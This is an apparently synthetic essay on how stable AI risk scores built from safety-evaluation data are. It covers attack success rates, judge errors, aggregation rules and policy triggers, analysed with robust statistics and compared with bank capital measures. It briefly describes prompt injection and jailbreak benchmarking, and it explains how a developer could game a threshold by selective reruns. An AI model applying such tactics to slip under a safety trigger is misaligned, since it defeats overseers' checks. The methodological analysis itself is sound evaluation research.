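# How Stable Are AI Risk Scores? Continuity and Robustness Requirements for Scores Built from Evaluation Data

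## From test results to a risk score and a commitment

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, usually before release and often again afterwards. Testers ask a model for help with a crime, hide malicious instructions in a document it has to process, or give it a task that normally takes a skilled hacker, and they record what happens. These results, usually one pass or fail per attempt at each test item, are the evaluation data. Developers and regulators condense them into a risk score, a single number or verdict meant to express how dangerous the model is. Increasingly, they also tie commitments to the score. If a model scores above a certain value, the developer may have to strengthen its safeguards or withhold it from release.

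Some of these scores depend heavily on a handful of results. If regrading one answer among several thousand can change "safe" to "dangerous", the commitment depends on that one answer. Robust statistics, which studies how much a result depends on small parts of the data, has tools for identifying such scores.

### From a decision to a test and back

Good test design starts from the decision that the test will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow deployment of a model that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official first settles on a threat model, an account of who might do what to whom. In this example, the attackers are developers employed at the infrastructure. They can already program and know the systems, so testing the model for those skills would add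 little. They lack the ability to move from machine to machine inside a network while running malicious code, so the official chooses to test for that capability, then sets the level at which it counts as dangerous.

Testing runs in the other direction, from single answers up to a verdict. Testers usually put each item to the model several times, because models generate text with some randomness and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another model, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An aggregation rule, such as an average, a maximum or a median, turns the marks into a score. The last step is the trigger, the value of a given score at which a policy requires an action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 describes how this process ended in one case. After a portfolio of tests, the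 company treated the model as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and deployed it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for two other models.

For harmful requests, the most common score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which testers got a harmful answer within a stated number of tries per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. A request that yields one harmful answer in a hundred tries counts as much as one that yields a hundred. The number of tries is therefore part of the definition, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses separate symbols for the rate at one try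 and at N tries.

### One model, four scores

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, for 20,000 attempts in all. The model never gives a harmful answer to 190 of the requests, and each attempt at the other 10 has a 1% chance of getting one. Four common aggregation rules give this model very different scores.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
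| Average over all attempts | 10 × 1% ÷ 200 | 0.05% |
| Share of requests with at least one success in 100 tries | 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ 200 | about 3.2% |
| Average over the worst 5% of requests | 10 requests at 1% each | 1% |
| "Yes" if any attempt at any request succeeds | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ | "yes", with probability above 99.99% |

One attempt at a weak request fails with probability 0.99, so a hundred in a row fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Each of the ten weak requests therefore succeeds at least once with probability 0.63, which gives an average of 6.3 requests out of 200, or 3.2%. For the yes-or-no verdict to show no success, all 1,000 attempts at weak requests would have to fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000.

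Under a policy that requires action at 1%, this model would need no action if scored by the average over attempts, but it would need action under the 100-try rule. Under the worst-5% average, it would score exactly 1%. All three rules are reasonable. The average over attempts fits a user who asks once, while the 100-try rule is closer to an attacker who keeps trying.

Real tests show the same spread. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), each in a different scenario, so the attacker succeeded in 2 of the 14 scenarios (14%). Against Claude Opus 5, five attempts succeeded (0.18%), all in one scenario (7%). Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer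 when we count successful attempts, but Opus 5 looks safer when we count scenarios. Anthropic calls the two models comparable because it cannot tell the difference from noise at such low rates. On a coding test Anthropic reported in July, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%).

### Small changes that can move a score

The smallest change is a rerun with new random samples. In the example, nine reruns in ten would find between 4 and 8 requests with a success, so the 100-try score would range from 2% to 4%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusal decisions flip between runs of real models. The flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least random word choice, to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The models were small (7 to 12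 billion parameters), so the exact rates may not hold for the largest ones.

Adding or dropping test items can matter more. The ten weak requests make up 5% of the example's test, and removing them lowers every score in the table to zero or "no". Adding ten more like them raises the 100-try score to about 6%. Item sets change between releases. In July Anthropic put the chance of a successful prompt injection against Opus 5 within 15 tries at 2.0%, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, and in September at 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new items may not explain the whole rise, because the September tests also let safety filters pass some requests to an older model.

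Grading errors are harder to see. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect on a score with one try per request. If α is the true success rate, the expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. They describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 46% and the other 60%, simply because the judge errs in different directions on their answers.

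When a single success is enough for a request to count, small grading errors add up over repeated attempts. If the judge in the 200-request example wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, the average over attempts rises from 0.05% to 0.15%. The 100-try score rises from 3.2% to about 12%, because each of the 190 safe requests now has 100 chances to be misgraded.

Replacing the judge is a much bigger change and can move a score by tens of percentage points. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B, an older open model, answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A program that counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave an attack success rate of 100%. A language model that also checked whether answers were specific and convincing gave 50%. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan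 and Hadfield-Menell (2026) crossed the prompts and scoring methods of five benchmarks over 13 models. They generated each answer only once, so that every scoring method was applied to the same text. One benchmark's prompts produced an unsafe rate of 97% with its own scoring method and about 12% with another's. Swapping the scoring method changed the unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The scoring method had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small.

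The number of tries has a more predictable effect. In the example, the share of requests with at least one success is 0.05% with one try, 0.5% with ten, 3.2% with a hundred and 5% with five hundred. It levels off there because only 5% of the requests are weak. The success rate averaged over all attempts stays at 0.05% however many tries are made.

Finally, real users may not ask for the same things as the testers. If weak requests made up 10% of what users ask instead of 5%, the average over attempts would double to 0.1% and the 100-try score would double to 6.3%. The average over the worst 5% would stay at 1%, because that group already consists entirely of weak requests. If they made up only 2.5%, all three scores would be half their values at 5%.

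Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model, but also on the threat model, the scoring rule, the sampling and the elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into drawing out a given behaviour. A change in any of these four can change the rate while the model stays the same.

### Validity, sampling error and stability

It helps to separate three questions about a score. One is validity, whether the score measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and anyone can apply it, but the result has nothing to do with safety. In one of their real cases, a set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Models that answer such questions get a high attack success rate without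 doing anything dangerous.

Expert graders do not guarantee correct results either. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an evaluation of mental health safety in which agreement among three certified psychiatrists was only 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Good agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since graders can agree on the wrong thing.

Sampling error is the variation between reruns of the same test on the same model. Running more attempts reduces it, and standard statistical methods can estimate its size.

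Stability concerns how much the score changes when a small part of the data changes, for whatever reason. Low sampling error does not guarantee it. In the 200-request example, the any-success verdict has almost no sampling error because practically every rerun ends in "yes". But for a model that never gives a harmful answer, one misgraded answer among 20,000 changes the verdict from the correct "no" to "yes". The same misgraded answer moves the average over attempts by 0.005 percentage points. More testing makes the any-success verdict more fragile, since every further attempt is another opportunity for a grading error.

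By contrast, an average of pass-or-fail marks from a short test may vary a good deal from run to run, but changing 1% of the marks moves it by at most one percentage point.

Work on AI evaluation has mostly dealt with validity and sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast the two and focus mainly on validity. Kaur requires an evaluation to have enough data, inputs that represent real use, and results that generalise beyond the test items, which are also matters of sampling error and validity. The discussion below focuses on stability and covers validity and sampling error where they are relevant to it. They often are, partly because stability alone is easy to achieve, as with a score that always equals zero.

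### Why a trigger needs a stable score

A jump in a score is tolerable in a table of results, because readers can look at the surrounding rows. Once a policy ties an action to the score, a jump also abruptly changes what the developer must do.

Gekker and colleagues note that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability may lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict may hold back useful models and make people less likely to trust it when a real danger appears. If a score is unstable, a few misgraded or missing answers can cause either error. The any-success verdict gives a false alarm if the judge misreads one harmless answer, and it misses the danger if testers happen to leave out the few requests on which the model fails.

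Disputes are another problem. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that experts can resolve without much argument, and they want the arguing done while the test is being designed, before anyone knows the result. That is difficult if each side can point to a few doubtful marks that would reverse the verdict. Disputes can arise even without this problem. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying that the test had reached its ceiling and that the targets were simulated people. These are reasonable objections to the test's validity, but Anthropic raised them about its own model after the score was in.

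A developer can also manipulate an unstable score without reporting a false number. Suppose a policy requires action when 3% or more of the 200 requests yield a success within 100 tries. The example model has an expected score of 3.2%, but it falls below the cutoff in about 28% of runs. A developer that runs the test three times and publishes the lowest score gets below the cutoff about 63% of the time. Any fixed cutoff has this weakness for models close to it, and a score that jumps extends the weakness to models far from it. Cutting the tries from 100 to 50 is more effective than rerunning the test, because it lowers the expected score to 2.0%, and a developer could defend the change as a way to save money.

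## Three tests of stability: continuity, influence and breakdown

Robust statistics has three standard ways to describe how a score changes when part of the data changes. A score is either continuous or not, and a continuous score cannot jump when the results change only a little. The influence function measures how fast the score moves when a very small share of unusual results enters the data. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad results that can make the score useless.

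Statisticians developed these tools mainly for measurements without an upper limit, such as financial losses. AI risk scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and this limited range changes the test results for some common scores. It also makes the usual breakdown point almost useless, so scores that trigger a policy need a version that counts how many evaluation results it would take to reverse a verdict.

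### A score as a function of a distribution

All three tools treat a score as a function of the whole distribution of results. F(x) is the share of results at or below x, and T(F) is the score. In the 200-request example, the results are the success rates of the requests, of which 95% are 0 and 5% are 0.01. Their mean is 0.0005 and their maximum is 0.01.

Testers see only n results, not F itself. The observed distribution, Fₙ, gives each result a weight of 1/n. Applying the formula to Fₙ yields T(Fₙ), which statisticians call a plug-in estimate.

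A score's stability depends on the unit of counting. If we count attempts instead of requests, the same test's results take only two values, 0 and 1, and 1% of the data means 200 attempts instead of two requests. Stability also depends on the estimation method. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) distinguishes the risk measure an analyst wants from the "effective" one the procedure computes. Because the two can differ in stability, the paper recommends choosing the measure and the estimation method together.

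### What counts as a small change

A small change in the data can mean that a few results change completely or that many change slightly. Statisticians measure these two kinds of change with different distances between distributions.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to any set of results. If testers replace a share ε of the items, the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation, however much the results on the new items differ from those on the old ones.

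Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount that results must move to turn one distribution into the other. For results on a number line, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. It is a suitable measure when a judge becomes slightly more lenient, or when a change in sampling settings moves every success rate a little.

Prokhorov distance allows for both kinds of change at once. Two distributions are within ε if we can pair up their results so that all but a share ε of the pairs differ by at most ε. In other words, most results may shift slightly and a few may be completely wrong. The Lévy distance is a close relative for results on a number line:

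d(F, G) = inf {ε > 0 : F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε for all x}.

The two distances can give different numbers, but the same sequences of distributions converge under both. The table gives the distances for three changes in the example's 200 success rates.

| Change | Total variation | Prokhorov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge marks every answer to two safe requests as harmful | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
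| Every request's success rate rises by one percentage point | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Testers swap ten safe requests for ten weak ones | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The second change is tiny in two of the distances. It is nearly as large as possible in the third, because almost every request ends up with a rate that was rare before. For single pass-or-fail marks, the choice of distance hardly matters, because the distribution depends only on the share of successes, and the distance between shares of p and q is |p − q| in all three.

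A score can be continuous in one distance but not in another. The share of requests with a success rate of at least 1%, which is 5% in the example, is continuous in total variation because replacing a share ε of the requests changes it by at most ε. But it is not continuous in Wasserstein distance. If the ten weak requests succeeded in 0.99% of attempts instead of 1%, the score would drop from 5% to zero, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions would be only 0.000005.

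### Hampel's theorem

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, gave the first general definition of robustness. Suppose we repeatedly draw n results from a population F and compute the score each time, then do the same with an almost identical population G. The score is qualitatively robust at F if the two distributions of scores are close whenever F and G are close enough, and if the same degree of closeness between F and G is enough for all large n.

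In symbols, let ℒₙ(T, F) be the distribution of the score over tests with n results drawn from F. For every ε > 0 there have to be a δ > 0 and an n₀ such that

d(F, G) ≤ δ implies d(ℒₙ(T, F), ℒₙ(T, G)) ≤ ε for all n ≥ n₀.

Checking this directly would mean simulating tests of every size on every nearby population. Hampel's theorem replaces the simulation with a property of the formula. Hampel proved that a continuous T gives robust estimates, and later work added the converse. In the form that Cont and colleagues use, the theorem covers plug-in estimates that are consistent, meaning that T(Gₙ) approaches T(G) as the test grows, for every distribution G under consideration. For these,

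T(Fₙ) is robust at F ⇔ T is continuous at F.

Continuity at F means that if distributions F₁, F₂, … approach F, then T(F₁), T(F₂), … approach T(F).

To see why continuity implies robustness, suppose T is continuous at F and testers draw a large sample from a nearby G. The sample's distribution is close to G and therefore to F, so by continuity its score is close to T(F). A large sample from F also has a score close to T(F), so the two sets of scores nearly coincide. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) proves the converse for a wider family of distances. If T is robust at F, large samples from F and a nearby G have similar scores. By consistency, these scores gather around T(F) and T(G) respectively, so T(F) and T(G) must also be close.

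The verdict "yes if any attempt succeeds" is an example of a score without continuity. A model that never gives a harmful answer and one that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts have distributions 0.0001 apart in any of the three distances. The first model always gets a "no", but the second gets a "yes" in about 86% of tests with 20,000 attempts and in more than 99.99% of tests with 100,000. However small the second model's rate is, if it is above zero, a large enough test will almost always give the two models different verdicts. The average over attempts differs by only 0.0001 between the two models, on tests of any size.

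The jump occurs only at a success rate of exactly zero. A large test gives a "yes" at both 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. The verdict is therefore unstable for models with success rates at or near zero, where a "no" is most justified.

Hampel's original condition is demanding. Cont and colleagues note that requiring robustness against every possible perturbation excludes even the ordinary mean if results have no upper limit. If one result out of a million changes from zero to ten million, the Prokhorov distance between the old and new data is only one millionth, but the mean rises by ten. Statisticians have responded by restricting the set of plausible distributions or by changing the distance. *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing* (2012) calls it "somewhat restrictive" to use only distances of the Lévy and Prokhorov kind, and describes the move to more general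 ones. The mean is continuous in Wasserstein distance, for example, because it never moves further than the results do on average. Whether a score is robust therefore depends on which distance is used.

### Influence: the effect of a few results

Continuity rules out jumps but leaves open how steeply a score can rise. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied the derivative of a score with respect to the distribution. Mix a small share ε of results with value x into the data, see how far the score moves, divide by ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

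IF(x; T, F) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε falls to 0.

Here δₓ is the distribution with all its weight at x. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of this function over all x. Multiplied by ε, it gives a rough upper limit on the error from a small share ε of bad results. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) also describes the influence function as a linear approximation to the error that contamination causes.

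For the mean, the influence of a result x is x minus the mean, which grows without limit if results can. For the median, it is 1/(2f) for results above the median and −1/(2f) for results below, where f is the density of results at the median. A result far above the median therefore has no more influence than one just above it, but if few results lie near the median, f is small and every result has a large influence. For the maximum, results at or below the current maximum have no influence, and any result above it has infinite influence, because even a tiny share of such results moves the maximum all the way to the new value.

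The formula for the mean gives the misgraded answer in the 200-request example an influence of 1 − 0.0005 = 0.9995. Multiplying this by the answer's share of the data, 1/20,000, gives the shift of 0.005 percentage points found earlier.

Cont and colleagues tested how well such formulas, which are exact only for infinitely large samples, predict the effect of adding one observation to a sample of realistic size. The predictions were excellent for most of their estimators, but not for quantiles. A quantile is the value that a given share of results stays below. In a finite sample, it moves in steps from one data point to the next, so adding an observation sometimes has no effect on it.

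### Breakdown: the effect of many results

The influence function describes very small amounts of contamination. Hampel's breakdown point covers large amounts. The version most used today, which Marusic and colleagues credit to Donoho and Huber (1983), applies to an actual data set. If X is the data set of n results and X′ any data set that differs from it in at most m of them, the breakdown point is

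ε*(T, X) = the smallest m/n for which |T(X′) − T(X)| can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose an AI agent steals 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 thousand dollars in five simulated break-ins. The mean is 3, the median 2 and the maximum 7. If someone mistakenly enters the 7 as 700, the mean rises to 141.6 and the maximum to 700, while the median stays at 2. A single false entry can raise the mean and the maximum without limit, so their breakdown point is one result in five. Two false entries can raise the median no higher than 7, which is still one of the real results. Three can raise it without limit, so its breakdown point is three in five.

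Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest share of false results a score can withstand, rather than the smallest share that can ruin it, which lowers each figure by one observation. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses this convention, so the mean and the maximum have a breakdown point of exactly zero. The notes also prove that the breakdown point stays below one half for any score that rises by the same amount when every result rises by that amount, because once half the results are false, there is no way to tell from the data which half is real.

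For the j-th smallest of n results, the notes give a breakdown point of min(j − 1, n − j)/n. The 190th of 200 results, roughly the 95th percentile, therefore tolerates ten bad results, or 5%. That figure describes only the score's weaker side, its vulnerability to false high values. Eleven of these can push the score up without limit, but pushing it down without limit takes 190 false low values. For a risk score, the first error raises a false alarm and the second hides a danger, so a single figure for both omits an important difference.

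### When scores lie between 0 and 1

Suppose the same five numbers, divided by ten, are the success rates of five harmful requests. The table gives the highest and lowest scores possible after changing one rate to any other value between 0 and 1.

| Score | Original | Highest after one replacement | Lowest after one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
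| Maximum | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so replacing a share ε of the results moves their mean by at most ε. A change of ε in Prokhorov distance moves the mean by at most 2ε, because a share ε of the results can shift by up to 1 and the rest shift by at most ε. The mean is therefore continuous in all three distances, and its gross-error sensitivity is at most 1. The standard objection to the mean, that one extreme value can move it arbitrarily far, does not apply to success rates.

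The maximum is discontinuous in all three distances. Mixing a share ε of results equal to 1 into any distribution moves the distribution by at most ε in each distance, but makes its maximum 1. One faulty item can therefore give a score of 100% to a model whose worst request succeeds in 1% of attempts, and adding more items does not lower that score.

The maximum is harder to lower than to raise. If a distribution has a maximum of M, some positive share of its results lies at or just below M. Lowering the maximum noticeably means changing that whole share, and a sufficiently close distribution cannot differ by that much. In symbols, if Fₖ approaches F, then lim inf max(Fₖ) ≥ max(F). The larger the share, the stronger this protection. In the 200-request example, ten requests have the maximum rate of 1%, so lowering the maximum means changing all ten, or 5% of the test. If only one request had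 that rate, dropping it would be enough. In the table's five results, one replacement lowers the maximum from 0.70 to 0.30.

Quantiles are a robust choice for many kinds of measurement, but a quantile of pass-or-fail marks shows only whether the success rate exceeds a cutoff, and it jumps from 0 to 1 at that cutoff. Suppose a share p of the marks are successes, recorded as 1, and the rest are failures, recorded as 0. The median is 0 if p is below one half and 1 if p is above it. The 95th percentile is 0 if p is below 5% and 1 if p is above it.

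Grading results on a finer scale helps only if they are spread out around the quantile. The theorem that Cont and colleagues adapt from Huber shows that a quantile is continuous wherever the distribution determines it uniquely. In the 200-request example, exactly 95% of the rates are 0 and the rest are 0.01, so any value between them could serve as the 95th percentile, and one request more or fewer decides whether the score is 0 or 0.01. Clarke (2009), in *A remark on robustness and weak continuity of M-estimators*, shows that the median is not robust throughout a neighbourhood of the assumed model, even if the model has no such gap, because some nearby distributions have one in the middle. Tukey's bisquare, an estimator of the centre that gives less weight to results far from it, is robust throughout such a neighbourhood.

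Pass-or-fail quantiles also show why a small influence does not guarantee stability. If 49% of the marks are successes, the median is 0 and stays there when the share of successes rises slightly, so every result has zero influence. But changing just over 1% of the marks from failure to success moves the median from 0 to 1.

The classical breakdown point does not detect this for bounded scores. Under the classical definition, a score breaks down only if it can become arbitrarily large, which a score between 0 and 1 cannot do. According to the MIT notes, any score confined to a closed, bounded range trivially has a breakdown point of 1. This applies to the mean, the maximum and the any-success verdict.

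When someone reports a breakdown point of 1, the statistician Xuming He first suspects that the notion does not fit the problem. His *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) shows that we can make any estimator of a centre unbreakable by cutting it off at −n and n, which satisfies the definition but defeats its purpose. *Breakdown and Groups* itself observes that the breakdown point has worked best for estimates of location, scale and regression, and that attempts to extend it further have not won general acceptance.

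Defining breakdown for a bounded score as the point where it reaches 0 or 1 makes the mean look far too robust. In the 200-request example, raising the average over attempts to 1 would take about 19,990 false successes, nearly the whole test. But if the policy requires action at 1%, 190 are enough, because the test already has about ten real successes. The intuitive meaning of breakdown, which He proposes to keep, is the smallest share of contamination that makes a statistic "totally uninformative or unusable". For a classification rule, He suggests, this could be the point at which the rule does no better than guessing. Likewise, a score meant to trigger an action becomes useless when its verdict is wrong.

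### The decision breakdown point

This leads to a measure that fits triggers. Suppose a policy requires action when the score S reaches a cutoff c. The decision breakdown point is the smallest share of results that someone would have to alter to reverse the verdict:

- upward, if S is below c: the smallest m/n for which some data set that differs in m results has a score of c or more (a false alarm, if the original verdict was right);
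- downward, if S is at or above c: the smallest m/n for which some such data set has a score below c (a missed alarm, if the original verdict was right).

For an average of pass-or-fail marks, this share equals the distance between the score and the cutoff, apart from rounding. With k successes in n attempts, reaching the cutoff c takes cn − k more successes, rounded up. For other rules, the share can be much smaller than that distance. The next table compares three triggers on the example's 20,000 attempts, both for a model that never gives a harmful answer and for the example model after a typical run, with ten successes spread over six requests.

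| Trigger | Marks to alter for a false alarm about the safe model | Marks to alter to reverse the verdict on the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts is 1% or more | 200 (1%) | 190, from "no action" to "action" |
| 3% or more of requests have a success in 100 tries | 6 (0.03%) | 1, from "action" to "no action" |
| Any attempt succeeds | 1 (0.005%) | 10, from "action" to "no action" |

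The any-success trigger is the easiest to set off, but it is harder to clear than the 100-try trigger because all ten successes have to be removed. Under the 100-try trigger, the six requests with a success are exactly the 3% that the policy requires. Since there are only ten successes across these six requests, at least one request has only one success, and regrading that answer as a failure clears the trigger.

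A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful will make about 20 such errors on the safe model. The first trigger needs 200, so these errors won't set it off, but they are more than enough to set off the other two.

Statisticians arrived at this idea through hypothesis tests, which also turn data into one of two decisions. Ylvisaker (1977), in *Test Resistance*, defined a test's resistance to acceptance and resistance to rejection, and proposed reporting both alongside the significance level. Ylvisaker recommended them especially for large samples, where a test can reject a hypothesis over a departure too small to matter, and applied them to a large data set on the first digits of numbers. Rieder (1982), in *Qualitative robustness of rank tests*, called a test robust if small changes in the distribution cause only small changes in its error probabilities. Rieder proved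 that this is equivalent to robustness in Hampel's sense for consistent test statistics, and defined breakdown points for tests.

In 1990 He, Simpson and Portnoy presented a general theory that separates two directions of breakdown in tests. Level breakdown occurs when contamination can make a true null hypothesis look false, and power breakdown occurs when it can make a false one look true. If the null hypothesis is "no action needed", level breakdown corresponds to a false alarm and power breakdown to a missed alarm. Xuming He later cited this work to explain why breakdown does not always mean the same for a test as for an estimate. Zero has no special role for most estimates, but it is often the null value that a test has to distinguish from other values.

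Those definitions describe a test in general, but a developer or regulator usually has one data set and wants to know how secure its verdict is. *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996), by Zhang, defines the breakdown point for the observed data as the smallest share of arbitrary contamination that flips the decision on that sample. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) builds on Zhang's definition and adds one-sided versions. A test that relies on a confidence interval changes its decision when an end of the interval crosses the hypothesised value, so the paper calculates how far m altered observations can move the estimate and its standard error. This generally gives only bounds, but the formulas are exact when the standard error is fixed in advance or when a policy compares a plain average with a cutoff.

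The decision breakdown point is a worst-case measure because it assumes that every altered result pushes in the same direction. *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters for a test of whether the scatter of data around a fitted line differs between parts of a data set. In theory, errors in about 8% of the observations can force the test to reject. In simulations with 10% of the observations contaminated at random, the test did not break down, and its false-alarm rate rose only to between 7% and 11%. But errors concentrated in one part of the data distorted the test at levels well below the theoretical limit.

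The same distinction applies to AI tests. A careful grader's occasional slips raise some scores and lower others, so they partly cancel out in an average. Errors by a judge that misreads one kind of answer all shift the average in the same direction, and so do the choices of a developer who decides which doubtful items to drop after seeing the results. The worst case is a realistic guide to the effect of these errors and choices.

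No scoring rule can have a high decision breakdown point on every data set. If one data set gets the verdict "no action" and another of the same size gets "action", the first can be turned into the second by changing one result at a time. The verdict must change at some step, and just before that step, changing a single result is enough to change it. With a continuous score, the verdict still jumps, but only for models whose scores are close to the cutoff.

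### Requirements for a score

These ideas give four requirements for a score that triggers a commitment. They can only rule scores out, since a score that always equals zero meets all four.

1. The score should be continuous in a named distance. Total variation is the natural choice if the main worry is replaced or missing items, Wasserstein distance if it is a slight drift in all results, and Prokhorov distance if both can happen together.

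2. Its influence should have a stated upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean has a limit of 1. The average of the worst 5% of results, a type of score familiar from bank regulation, has a limit of 20, because each result in that group carries up to 20 times as much weight. The maximum has no limit.

3. A verdict should have a minimum decision breakdown point in each direction before anyone acts on it. The share of results that the judge is likely to get wrong is a sensible lower limit, with extra room if the errors may all point the same way. The two minimums can differ, since a missed danger and a false alarm have different costs.

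4. The score should be monotone, so that better performance on dangerous tasks never lowers it. Cont and colleagues list the equivalent condition for finance, where a portfolio that always pays at least as much as another cannot count as riskier. Means, maximums and quantiles all meet this requirement, but some methods that protect a score against outliers do not. Suppose testers average the five success rates 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 after discarding any rate more than 0.5 above the median. The score is 0.3. If the model improves on the last request and succeeds 80% of the time, that rate counts as an outlier and the score falls to 0.2. Tukey's bisquare has the same defect in a smoother form, because a result loses weight as it moves away from the centre. A developer whose model became much better at one dangerous task could then report a lower risk.

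## What bank regulation learned about stable and tail-sensitive measures

Bank supervisors faced the problem of unstable risk scores well before AI developers did. Banks must hold capital against losses on the securities they trade. *In-depth introduction*, a guide on the trade site Risk.net, recounts that since 1996 international rules have let banks calculate the amount with their own risk models. A higher estimated loss obliges the bank to hold more capital. If the estimate jumps when one scenario in the data changes, the bank has to find capital at short notice. An estimate that ignores rare, very large losses may leave the bank with too little capital to survive one.

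### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Let X be the loss on a portfolio over a fixed period, with gains counted as negative losses. Value at risk (VaR) at level p is a quantile of X:

VaRₚ(X) = inf {x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ p}.

A 99% VaR of $9 million means that the loss stays at or below $9 million with a probability of at least 99%. The size of the losses in the remaining 1% of cases has no effect on it. Expected shortfall (ES) averages VaR over all levels from p upwards:

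ESₚ(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaRᵤ(X) du, for u from p to 1.

If the distribution has no jumps, ES is a tail average, meaning the average loss in the worst share a = 1 − p of cases.

*Robustness issues on regulatory risk measures* (Wang, 2018) gives the example of a position that loses 100 million with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99.9% VaR is zero, but its 99.9% ES is 10 million.

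For a long time the main academic argument for ES was subadditivity, the requirement that merging two portfolios should not raise measured risk:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Without subadditivity, a bank could lower its capital requirement by splitting one portfolio into two on paper. Suppose two independent loans each have a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero because its chance of loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one defaults is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is $100 million. The 99% ES is $80 million for each loan and about $101 million for the pair, well below the sum of $160 million. Financial mathematicians call a measure coherent if it is subadditive and meets three simpler conditions, including the monotonicity described earlier. ES is coherent, but VaR isn't because it fails subadditivity.

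### One added loss

Cont and colleagues argued that stability matters at least as much as coherence. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, supplied by the French bank Société Générale, and calculated a 99% VaR of $8.887 million and a 99% ES of $9.291 million. They then added one scenario, varied its size, and recalculated both measures.

With 1,000 scenarios, their VaR is the eleventh-largest loss. Adding a loss larger than the tenth-largest makes the tenth-largest the eleventh, so VaR rises only to that value, however large the new loss is. ES keeps rising with the size of the new loss. An added loss of $20 million raises ES by about 12%, and one of $100 million would nearly double it.

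The influence functions describe the same contrast for large samples. If f is the density of losses at VaR, a new loss z has the following influence:

| Measure | z above VaR | z below VaR |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | (1 − a)/f | −a/f |
| ES | (z − VaR)/a + VaR − ES | VaR − ES |

A new loss has a bounded influence on VaR, but its influence on ES grows linearly with the size of the loss, with a slope of 1/a, which is 100 at the 99% level. In a data set of 1,000 losses, each extra million dollars in the new loss therefore adds about $100,000 to ES.

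These formulas hold for measures computed directly from the recorded losses, but many banks first fit a standard distribution to the data. With a fitted normal distribution, the influence of a new loss on either measure grows with the square of its size, because the fit depends on the squared losses, while with a fitted Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it grows linearly. A VaR from a normal fit is therefore more sensitive to one huge loss than an ES computed directly from the data, so a rule that requires VaR but doesn't specify the estimation method does not guarantee stability.

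### Why subadditivity and Hampel robustness conflict

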